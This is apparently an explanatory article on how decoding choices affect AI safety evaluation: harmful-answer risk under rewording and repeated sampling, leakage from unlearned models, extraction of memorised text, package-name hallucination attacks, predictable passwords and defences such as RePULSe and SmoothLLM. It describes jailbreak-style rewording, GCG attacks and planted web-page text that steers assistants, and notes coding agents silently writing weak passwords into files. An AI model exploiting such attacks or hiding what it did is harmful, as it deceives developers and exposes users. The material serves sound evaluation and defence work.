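Per-prompt risk applies only to a prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and then estimated the risk of every version. Rewriting often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's risk was about 0.0000001 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 rewrites. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45, and for Phi-4, from about 0.000001 to 0.19.

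A model can refuse under greedy decoding even when its risk is 0.28 or 0.45, so a greedy test could have missed these changes. At a risk of 0.28, however, ten samples would include at least one harmful answer 96% of the time.

These estimates come from importance sampling, but ordinary sampling supports them. On 100 of the requests, each model answered the original wording and the worst rewrite 100 times:

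| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewrite would have a smaller effect. Some rewrites may also ask for something slightly milder than the original, which a model could answer more readily. But users often rephrase a question after a refusal they don't like, and a tester would not learn how the model responds to the new wording by taking 100 more samples with the original.

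If a user tries several wordings with risks $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one harmful answer becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

One bad wording can account for almost all of the combined risk. If nine wordings each have a risk of 0.0001 and a tenth has a risk of 0.28, the combined risk is just over 0.28.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

Users will write far more prompts than any developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the highest risk among many future prompts from a much smaller test. Their method works as follows:

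1. Estimate the risk of every prompt in the test set, and take the ten highest.
2. Convert each risk $p$ into the score $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are, such as one prompt in 100 or one in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts and convert the scores back into risks.

The straight line means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a risk of 0.001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of 0.01. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more steps bring it to 3.1 and then 2.0, which forecasts a risk of about 0.05 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and found no risk above 0.01 would therefore have reason to expect much higher risks among 100,000.

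Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using automatically written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method, which extrapolates from the ten highest risks, underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the risks.

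A factor of ten can separate a negligible risk from a serious one. The larger weakness is that the main experiments, to save computation, measured the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence, which misses every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller experiment sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest risk would exceed 0.5.

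The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it can't account for an opponent who adapts to the model's replies. Angell and colleagues made similar, accurate forecasts from their own estimates, but they randomly split the rewrites into a test set and a set of "unseen" prompts. Different wordings of the same 309 requests could therefore appear in both sets, which makes the forecast easier than one for new requests.

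### How many attempts a test should report

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. Larsen bases this advice on how often the most common classification in a small sample matches the most common one among all 20 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched in 92.5% of cases, three in 95.1% and ten in 97.8%.

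These numbers don't measure the risk of a harmful answer. If a prompt has a risk of 0.2, most of its answers are harmless, so a majority vote becomes more likely to label it safe as the number of samples grows. The finding that one greedy answer was 98.7% reliable has the same problem. It measures how often that answer got the same classification as most of five greedy answers to the same prompt, not what sampling would produce.

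A report on harmful responses should give the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer after 1, 10, 100 and more samples, along with the average rate per sample. The average describes ordinary use, while the share after repeated sampling shows what a persistent user can achieve. Both depend on the temperature, so the report should state that too. Wan and colleagues add that testers should state what they count as harmful, name the judge and its cutoff, and compare its judgments with a small sample of human ratings.

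Angell and colleagues note that some safety evaluations already draw hundreds of samples per prompt. If 300 samples contain no harmful answer, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that any one answer is harmful is 1%. If the risk were that high, a person who asked the same question 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

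## Does silence under greedy decoding mean that a model has forgotten?

No, silence under greedy decoding shows only that picking the most probable token at each step no longer produces the answer. The answer may still be probable enough for sampling to produce it. This matters most in unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A developer may have to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous biological knowledge, and training a new model without that material usually costs too much.

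Most unlearning methods use two sets of examples: a forget set with material that the model should lose and a retain set with material that it should keep. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient difference (GradDiff) directly lowers the probability of the forget answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises the model according to how probable those answers still are compared with the original model. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal representation of the forget examples towards a random direction.

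The usual test decodes one greedy answer to each question about the forget set and compares it with the correct answer. With greedy decoding, the test takes little compute, is repeatable and makes methods easy to compare. TOFU, a common benchmark, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them, for example 20.

### How a suppressed answer comes back

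Unlearning can make the first token of an answer improbable without changing much of what follows it. Suppose the first token of a name falls to a probability of 0.05, while each of the ten tokens after it still has 0.98. The whole name then has a probability of 0.041. Greedy decoding never produces it, because another first token is more probable, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of 50 samples will contain it. Copied sentences in translation also have an improbable beginning and a predictable rest.

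*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unlearned model that should have forgotten that a driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After the pound sign, "4" had an average probability of 0.18. Once the model had written "4", the probabilities of later tokens in the price averaged 0.64 and 0.86. These averages come from only two leaking answers, so they illustrate how a leak can happen but don't show how common it is.

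The sampling settings matter a lot. Suppose the most probable first token has a probability of 0.5, the first token of the secret has 0.2, and many other tokens share the rest. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.2$ amounts to greedy decoding here. A temperature of 0.2 without a top-p cutoff lowers the probability of the secret's first token to about 0.01, but at least one of 128 samples will still start with it 73% of the time.

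Reisizadeh and colleagues found this pattern on TOFU. At temperature 1 and $p = 0.2$, leakage stayed nearly constant however many answers they drew. At temperature 0.2 and $p = 1$, it rose as they drew more. In one case, they asked an NPO model to name an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. At temperature 0.2, the most revealing of 128 answers gave a wrong name when $p = 0.2$ and the right one when $p = 1$.

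### Upper limits on the chance of a leak

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed a test that samples $n$ answers to a question, scores each for leakage, and computes an upper limit that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They generally used 1,024 answers and $\alpha = 0.01$.

If each answer is scored as leaking or not, the limit is the highest leak probability that would still give a chance of at least $\alpha$ of seeing no more leaks than were observed. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the limit is 0.45%, by the same calculation as for a run of harmless answers in a safety test. If ten leak, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is about 2%.

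For a score $X$ between 0 and 1, such as the overlap with the correct answer, they use

$$\Pr(X > x) \le \frac{\#\{i : X_i > x\}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

This limit holds for every threshold $x$ at once, but it is loose. With 1,024 answers, the last term is 0.047, so the limit can't fall below 4.7% even if no answer exceeds the threshold. Reducing that term to 0.001 would take 2.3 million answers. A tester who cares about only one threshold can get a tighter limit by fixing it in advance and using the yes/no limit.

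Scholten and colleagues also give bounds on the mean and standard deviation of the score. During development, they suggest using the sample mean plus twice the sample standard deviation, which is simpler but carries no guarantee. Each guarantee holds only for one wording of the question and one choice of sampling settings, and depends on detecting leaks reliably.

One experiment used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10%. A limit of 10% corresponds to about 80 leaks in 1,024 answers, so the leaks were not isolated accidents.

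On one TOFU question, unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had very different spreads of sampled scores. Some of the spread may come from differences in wording, because the score was ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, although the correct genre is historical fiction.

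Scholten and colleagues applied the same approach to harmful requests. They show one example request for each of three models, and in each case the sampled answers were on average more toxic than the greedy one. One request per model is too little evidence to conclude that this holds in general.

### Making the answers less varied

Scholten and colleagues then tried to prevent leaks by adding an entropy term to the training loss. On forget questions, this term concentrates the model's next-token probabilities on fewer tokens, so sampling rarely departs from the greedy answer. A smaller term with the opposite sign preserves variety on the retain set.

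Lowering entropy does not always stop a secret from leaking under sampling. If a wrong token has probability 0.6 and the secret's first token 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. Changing the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers it to 0.06, but 100 samples would still have a 63% chance of including the secret's token at least once. The method therefore adds a rule that sets the temperature to 0 whenever the average probability of the top token exceeds 0.9. This rule stops the remaining leaks only while the developer controls the decoder, because anyone who can download the model can ignore it.

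In their own tests, stronger entropy training reduced the variation in leakage on forget questions almost to zero, with no consistent loss of general ability. In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, training with the entropy loss led to slightly more leakage than plain NPO. However, they used a different model and a learning rate ten times lower, and they describe only the loss, not the temperature rule.

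### Counting leaks among several answers

The measure in *Leak@k* is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples. For a yes/no score, this is the probability of at least one leak in $k$ tries. To estimate it, a tester draws $n$ answers, with $n \ge k$, and counts the number $c$ that leak:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no leak. Suppose two of ten answers leak and $k = 5$. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of them avoid both leaks. The estimate is

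$$1 - \frac{56}{252} \approx 0.78$$

Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the formula for repeated tries would give only 0.67. The estimator is right on average, but this shortcut is too low. For graded scores, the equivalent estimator averages the highest score over all groups of $k$ answers. Three answers with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 form three pairs, whose highest scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate for $k = 2$ is 0.67.

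Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and calculated the measure for values of $k$ up to 128. They tested unlearning methods on TOFU, on questions about BBC news articles (MUSE-News), and on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology (WMDP). The temperature and top-p settings ranged from 0 to 1.

The table shows results on TOFU for a Llama model with one billion parameters, sampled at temperature 1 without a top-p cutoff. An answer counts as a leak if a second model judges that it implies the correct answer. The retrained model was trained without the forget set. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that ranks the two training goals by priority instead of adding them.

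| Model | Greedy answer leaks | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO with entropy loss | 25.2% | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Retrained | 8.3% | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

For the unlearned models, the greedy answer leaks about as often as a single sampled answer. Drawing more samples makes a leak much more likely. But greedy decoding and sampling differ a lot on individual questions. With NPO, the greedy answer was safe on 81% of the questions, but 10.7% of the sampled answers to those questions leaked. On the other 19%, the greedy answer leaked, but only 62.4% of the sampled answers did. These differences nearly cancel out, so the overall leak rates are similar.

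The greedy test also ranked the methods well. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the order mostly stayed the same across settings and values of $k$, whereas two models swapped places in the tests with harmful requests. On TOFU, however, a method called LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO with one sample (4.9% against 10.9%) but more with 128 (60.2% against 55.2%).

### What a model that never saw the text gets right

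The bottom row of the table shows that an apparent leak among 128 answers doesn't prove that a model remembers. The retrained model can't have remembered the forgotten authors, yet at least one of its 128 answers counted as a leak for 62.2% of the questions. Some questions are easy to guess, such as those about the genre an author writes in. False flags also add up over many answers, as they do in safety tests. If just one of 200 answers to a question is wrongly flagged, the estimated chance of at least one flagged answer is already 0.64 for $k = 128$.

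A MUSE-News example shows the same problem. The question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Three unlearned models gave no useful answer under greedy decoding but produced 669 at least once in 64 samples. So did the model retrained without the article. Because 666 appears in the question, a number close to it is a natural guess. In two other examples, the retrained model also gave the right number of job cuts at Vodafone and the right amount of stolen data.

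A fair test therefore subtracts the retrained model's score. With 128 samples, the excess is 26.4 percentage points for the original model, 21.3 for GradDiff and 12.3 for NPO. BLUR-NPO scores 7 points below the retrained model, so its score of 55.2% is not evidence that it remembers anything.

Subtracting the retrained model's score can understate what a model remembers, because questions that the retrained model gets right can't add to the difference. If remembering and guessing were independent, NPO's score of 74.5% would mean that it still recalled the answer to about a third of the questions. After the correction, there is still evidence that NPO and GradDiff forget incompletely, but it is much weaker than the uncorrected scores suggest. On MUSE-News, NPO's score reaches 94% with 128 samples, but the table with that result includes no score for a retrained model.

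Guessing is an even bigger problem in multiple-choice tests. Someone who picks one of four options at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. An RMU model's score on WMDP rose with the number of samples, but this is weak evidence by itself. The model's written answers, given without options, also revealed more with more samples, which is stronger evidence.

The NPO model's score on WMDP stayed at 26%, close to chance, but the model had not forgotten selectively. It wrote gibberish, and it chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" more than 90% of the time when Reisizadeh and colleagues added that option.

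### Training on the leaks

The training method proposed in *Leak@k*, called RULE, looks for leaks during unlearning:

1. Run an existing unlearning method for a while.
2. Sample several answers to every forget question from the current model.
3. Add the answers that leak to the forget set.
4. Continue the unlearning with the larger set, then return to step 2.

RULE also adds suitable sampled answers to the retain set to protect the model's other knowledge. On TOFU, its version of GradDiff leaked 0.1% of the time with one sample and 4.1% with 128, and it had the highest retain score of all the methods compared. (A check of the measure's stability lists a method with the same name at 83% for 128 samples, but the numbers match plain GradDiff, so the label is probably wrong.) RULE with NPO was less successful on MUSE-News. Its leakage score with 128 samples was 68%, compared with 79% for BLUR-NPO,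 and its retain score was 0.20, down from 0.32 for the original model.

The 4.1% is far below the retrained model's 62.2%, which is not quite what we would expect from forgetting. A model that avoids the right answer much more often than an uninformed one is still using information about it. If a question has only two plausible answers, always avoiding one reveals that it is the right one. The method also trained the model on the test questions, so its result may not hold for other wordings.

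### Asking in other words

In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) vary the question as well as the answer. They used NPO to make a Llama 2 model forget an invented author born in Kuwait City. When they asked for the author's "full name" in the wording of the forget set, the model gave a wrong name, Rashed Al-Kuwaiti. But it gave the right one, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, when they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author".

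Their test has another language model write several versions of each question. The test keeps a version only if the unlearned model's answers to it are, on average, at least as probable as its answers to the original, because confident answers tended to leak more. For most questions, the correlation between confidence and leakage was between 0.6 and 0.8. The test then samples several answers to each remaining version and combines their scores.

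On the Harry Potter model, this test found questions with a leakage score above 0.6 that sampling answers to the original wording had missed. The selection favours wordings likely to cause leaks, so the result is closer to what a persistent user could achieve than to what a typical user would see.

Cheng and colleagues also propose a training loss that extends RMU. It pushes the model's representation of a forget question towards a random vector and also away from the representations of several rewordings. On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the data, the loss gave a Llama 2 model a mean leakage score of 0.081, half the 0.162 of the best earlier method. When the model had to forget only 1%, the score was barely lower than the earlier method's, at 0.153 against 0.157.

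These scores also measure overlap in wording. The random vector is meant to make the output meaningless, so it can lower the score more than a fluent wrong answer would. The results don't include a score for a retrained model, which would have shown how low a model without the knowledge normally scores.

### Memorised training text

Similar tests measure how much of its training text a model can reproduce word for word. The usual version gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether its greedy continuation matches the next 50. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most such tests use greedy decoding or a single query.

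Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how one token can stop greedy decoding from reproducing a memorized passage. Pythia 12B, an open research model, matched a training passage for 36 tokens under greedy decoding, then diverged because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Given that token, every later token in the passage would again have been the most probable. With top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens (here 40), the whole passage had a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six tries on average to get it.

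This kind of test needs no repeated sampling. The tester knows the exact passage, so multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the chance of producing it in one try, and from that the chance in any number of tries. The table shows the results for 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were part of the models' training data:

| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extractable by sampling, without a limit on tries |
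|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The right-hand column stays well below 100% because top-k sampling cannot produce a passage that contains a token outside the top 40. The larger model has a wider gap in percentage points but a smaller ratio, about five to one instead of seven to one.

Greedy decoding can overstate the risk from a user who samples only a few times. Suppose a passage counts as extractable only if the user has at least a 50% chance of getting it. For Pythia 2.8B, the user then needs more than 17 samples per passage to match the greedy extraction rate of 1.3%. The choice of test can also change which model looks worse. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of tries.

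Hayes and colleagues compare rates only for greedy decoding and sampling, though they mention that Carlini and colleagues tested beam search in 2022. In the Pythia 12B example, the training passage was more probable overall than the greedy text, so a wider search might have found it. We can't tell from this one example how many other passages beam search would recover.

Guessing matters much less here, because a model is unlikely to produce 50 particular tokens by chance. Hayes and colleagues checked this by running Pythia 2.8B on emails that it had not seen in training. Only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of being reproduced within 500,000 tries, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) criticises what appears to be this check as small-scale, because it covered one small Pythia model but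 supported claims about larger and better ones. A match under greedy decoding needs less defence, because researchers widely accept such a match with known training text as evidence of memorisation, according to the same paper.

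## Is a random decoder safer against an opponent?

A random decoder is safer than greedy decoding against an opponent who has to know the output in advance, but less safe against one who can keep asking until a harmful answer appears. A mathematical result from 2024 shows that sampling can beat greedy decoding in the worst case, but the adversary in that result represents errors in the model, so it has limited bearing on human opponents.

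### The Decoding Game

Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024), in *Decoding Game*, treat text generation as a game between two players. The Strategist chooses how to generate text from the model's probabilities. Nature chooses the true probabilities of the language, which may differ from the model's by a limited amount, and picks the ones that are worst for the Strategist. Nature knows the Strategist's method but not the outcome of its random draws. For a single token, the game is

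$$\max_{q}\;\min_{p:\,d(p,\hat p)\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $\hat p$ stands for the model's probabilities, $p$ for the true ones, and $q$ for the probabilities with which the decoder picks each token. The distance $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $\hat p$, which is the amount of probability Nature moves from some tokens to others. The sum in the formula is the expected log of the chosen token's true probability. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, Nature can't move any probability, so greedy decoding is optimal.

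Suppose there are only two tokens, with model probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and Nature may shift 0.2. The first token's true probability then lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Nature's best move is always one of these two extremes, because the sum is a concave function of the shift. The table shows what three decoders achieve against each move:

| Decoder | True probability of first token is 0.4 | True probability of first token is 0.8 | Guaranteed |
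|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first token | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.92 |
| Picks it 60% of the time (ordinary sampling) | −0.75 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Picks it 61.3% of the time | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 |

The best decoder does equally badly against both of Nature's moves, which happens when it picks the first token with probability $\ln 3/(\ln 2+\ln 3)$, or 0.613. But if the model's probabilities are exactly right, this guarantee lowers the average score to −0.67, compared with −0.51 for always picking the first token.

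### Why a third token matters

Chen and colleagues' general solution doesn't cover this example because it assumes that $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the probability of the most probable token but at least as large as that of the least probable one. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the least probable token has a probability of 0.4. A real vocabulary nearly always meets this condition because it contains thousands of very rare tokens.

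The difference matters because Nature can move probability to rare tokens that the decoder never picks. With only two tokens, whatever Nature takes from one goes to the other, so a decoder that sometimes picks each gets part of it back.

For the general case, Chen and colleagues give each token with a probability above $\varepsilon$ a weight:

$$w(v)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\log\dfrac{\hat p(v)}{\hat p(v)-\varepsilon}}$$

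The best decoder goes down the list from the most probable token and keeps adding tokens until the next one fails a test. It then samples from the tokens it has kept, in proportion to their weights. The $I$-th token passes if its probability is above $\varepsilon$ and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} w_i \log\frac{\hat p_i}{\hat p_I}\le\varepsilon$$

For the second token, this inequality simplifies to $\hat p_1-\hat p_2\le\varepsilon$. Greedy decoding is therefore optimal whenever the top token leads by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and Nature may again shift 0.2. The lead is 0.21, so the best decoder always picks the first token, and adding the third token has removed the whole advantage of randomness.

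With probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the first token's lead is small enough that sampling can beat greedy decoding in the worst case. The best decoder picks the first token 53.5% of the time and the second 46.5%, which guarantees a score of at least −1.02, compared with −1.20 for greedy decoding. It never picks the third token, because Nature could reduce that token's true probability to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so sampling from all three tokens has no guaranteed minimum score.

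Top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ does nearly the same thing here. It also drops the third token, and it picks the other two with probabilities of 52.6% and 47.4%. The results are similar because $w(v)$ is close to $\hat p(v)$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so the best decoder roughly cuts off the tail and rescales the rest. But top-p sampling sets its cutoff by fixing the total probability of the tokens it keeps, so reproducing it in the game would require a different $\varepsilon$ at every step.

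For longer texts, finding the best overall strategy would take far too much computation. Chen and colleagues instead solve the game one token at a time, and prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee among decoders that don't look ahead. Beam search looks ahead, using the probabilities of later tokens to decide which earlier ones to keep, so the proof doesn't compare it with sampling.

They also built a practical decoder from the theory and had it continue web texts. With Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.858 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text that goes up to 1. Top-p sampling scored 0.853, greedy decoding 0.537, and another sampling method did best with 0.890. The decoder's best settings allowed Nature to shift 0.95 or 0.99 of the probability, which is usually outside the range that the proof covers. The test involved no attacks, so it doesn't show that the decoder resists an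 opponent.

### From Nature to human opponents

A human opponent has different aims and powers from Nature. In the game, an output is bad if it would be improbable in real language. But a harmful answer can be fluent and probable, so a decoder could do well in the game and still produce one. A human opponent can also choose the prompt, test it beforehand and try again after a failure.

Suppose an attacker wants to plant text on a web page to make AI assistants do something harmful. The attacker tries different texts on a copy of the model and finds one for which the harmful response has probability 0.6 and is also the greedy response. If 100 assistants read the page, the attack works on all 100 under greedy decoding but on only about 60 under sampling. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that deterministic decoding makes an exploit reliably reproducible once someone has found it.

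Now suppose the best text the attacker can find gives the harmful response a probability of only 0.3, and the greedy response is a refusal. Greedy decoding stops the attack every time, while sampling lets it through to about 30 assistants. A user who can send the same text ten times has a 97% chance of at least one harmful response under sampling and none under greedy decoding. In summary:

| What the opponent does | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
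|---|---|---|
| Tests a prompt in advance and uses it on many people | Works on everyone or no one | Works on some of them |
| Repeats one prompt | Gains nothing after the first try | Gets a new chance each time |
| Rewords the prompt after every refusal | Gets a new chance with each wording | Gets a new chance with each wording and each repeat |
| Guesses an output that someone else received | Needs one guess | May need many guesses |

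(On a real server, rounding can change some greedy answers, so the entries for greedy decoding are slightly too absolute.)

Many opponents, such as users of a public chatbot, can both test prompts in advance and repeat them, so neither decoder protects against them in every case. A service can limit the number of tries per user, but its operator can't know how many prompts an attacker has tested on a private copy of an open model, which is a reason not to rely on a fixed answer merely because it has been safe so far.

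### Invented package names

The clearest real examples of predictable output that attackers can exploit come from programming. Developers install packages, which are ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model typical programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in its answers, and register malicious packages under those names. A developer who later gets the same recommendation and follows it installs the attacker's code.

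Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models and collected more than 205,000 different invented package names. They also reran 500 of the prompts that had produced such names, ten times each. According to the security company Socket, 43% of the names came back every time. Root.cz's Czech report, *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, adds that 39% appeared only once, so the runs must have involved chance. Even a name with a 93% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only about half the time. Many of the recurring names must therefore have had a probability close to 1, and sampling offers almost no protection against those.

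The problem persists in newer models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. The models mostly ran at their default settings, which normally means sampling, so greedy decoding doesn't explain the overlap. An attacker can predict these names because several models give them a high probability.

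Attackers can't register every invented name, because the registries block some of them. Outsiders could have registered 53 names on an earlier, longer version of the shared list. Attackers don't seem to be exploiting the opportunity on a large scale. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

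In an earlier experiment, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Some of these downloads may have come from automated tools, so probably fewer than 30,000 developers followed a model's advice.

An invented package name can also spread without the model when people copy it, and changing the decoder then no longer helps. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that "react-codeshift", apparently a mixture of two real package names, reached 237 code repositories as people copied AI-written instructions.

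The same thing happens with web addresses. Kumari's *What is AI squatting?* reports a case in which several models repeatedly made up the same address for a national postal service's marketplace. Attackers registered the address 23 days after researchers observed this, and used it to steal payment details and identity documents. The attackers may not have got the address from a model, since a person could also think of a plausible address.

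Checking whether a package exists is a more direct defence than adding randomness. *PackMonitor* (2026) does this during decoding to keep invented names out of the answer. The check doesn't help if an attacker has already registered the invented name, because the package then exists. A developer also has to check who published the package and how long it has been available.

### Guessable passwords

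A password is useful only if nobody can predict it, which makes it a good test of how random a random decoder is. For Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password many times, in a new conversation each time. One particular 16-character password kept coming back:

| Temperature | Number of runs | Runs that produced this password |
|---|---|---|
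| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 18 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |

Sampling is clearly better than greedy decoding here, but an attacker who tried only this password would still have guessed right in 36% of runs at temperature 0.7. The lower share at temperature 1 may be due to chance, since even if the true rate were still 36%, the password would appear at most twice in ten runs about a quarter of the time. Temperature 1 is also the highest setting Claude allows.

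Irregular estimated that the passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 for random characters. Each bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so 27 bits correspond to about 134 million. Even the 27-bit estimate overstates the passwords' safety, because an attacker would try the most common one first. If a password appears 36% of the time, an attacker's first guess is as likely to be correct as it would be against a random password with 1.5 bits of entropy.

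Other models also generated predictable passwords. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with "v", and Irregular estimated from the model's token probabilities that a 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy instead of more than 120. Some coding agents put such passwords into configuration files without telling the developer.

The solution is to have a program choose the password. A random number generator designed for security gives every character the same chance, whereas a sampling decoder picks characters according to the model's uneven probabilities. An agent that can run commands can call such a generator with one line of code.

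### Making harmful answers less probable

Changing the decoder helps against some opponents and hurts against others. Training the model to give harmful answers a lower probability should help against both kinds. If training reduced a prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer from 0.001 to 0.00001 per try, an opponent with 1,000 tries would have a 1% chance of success instead of 63%. Training should also leave fewer prompts whose greedy answer is harmful.

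Ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less effective at this as it succeeds. It samples answers from the model, scores them with a reward model, and makes answers with low scores less probable. Once bad answers are rare, they hardly ever appear among the samples, so training seldom lowers their probability any further. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It looks for bad answers with the help of a distribution that favours them:

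$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ determines how strongly $\sigma$ favours low rewards. Suppose a model gives a good answer with reward 5 a probability of 0.999 and a bad answer with reward −5 a probability of 0.001. With $\beta=1$, the bad answer has a probability of 0.96 under $\sigma$.

Each training step works as follows:

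1. Sample answers from the model and apply ordinary reinforcement learning to them.
2. Sample answers from a second model, which learns during training to imitate $\sigma$. Weight them to correct for the difference between the second model and $\sigma$.
3. Lower the main model's probability of these answers.
4. Update the second model, because $\sigma$ changes whenever the main model does.

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained an old model, DistilGPT2, to continue the words "This man is a" with up to two tokens. With continuations this short, they could calculate the total probability of offensive ones exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

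They then trained two chat models with 135 million and one billion parameters. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers when that rate was low, although it made only half as many updates to the main model. They also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen bad answer more probable when added to a prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers was bad, so the test covered an opponent who both prepares a prompt and retries. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate of these attacks.

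This evidence is promising but limited. The attack test used only ten prompts. The reward model used in training was also used to judge which answers were bad, so the models may have learned to avoid low scores without becoming safer to the same extent. The method also did worse than longer ordinary training in settings where the main model was still improving. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it would work for the largest models, and warn that a capable second model would be dangerous if stolen, because its purpose is to produce bad answers.

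### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

Another defence leaves the model as it is and adds randomness to the input. Some attacks depend on an exact string of characters, so a few random typing errors can break them. *SmoothLLM* (2023) uses this in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a certain percentage of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
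3. Use an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful.
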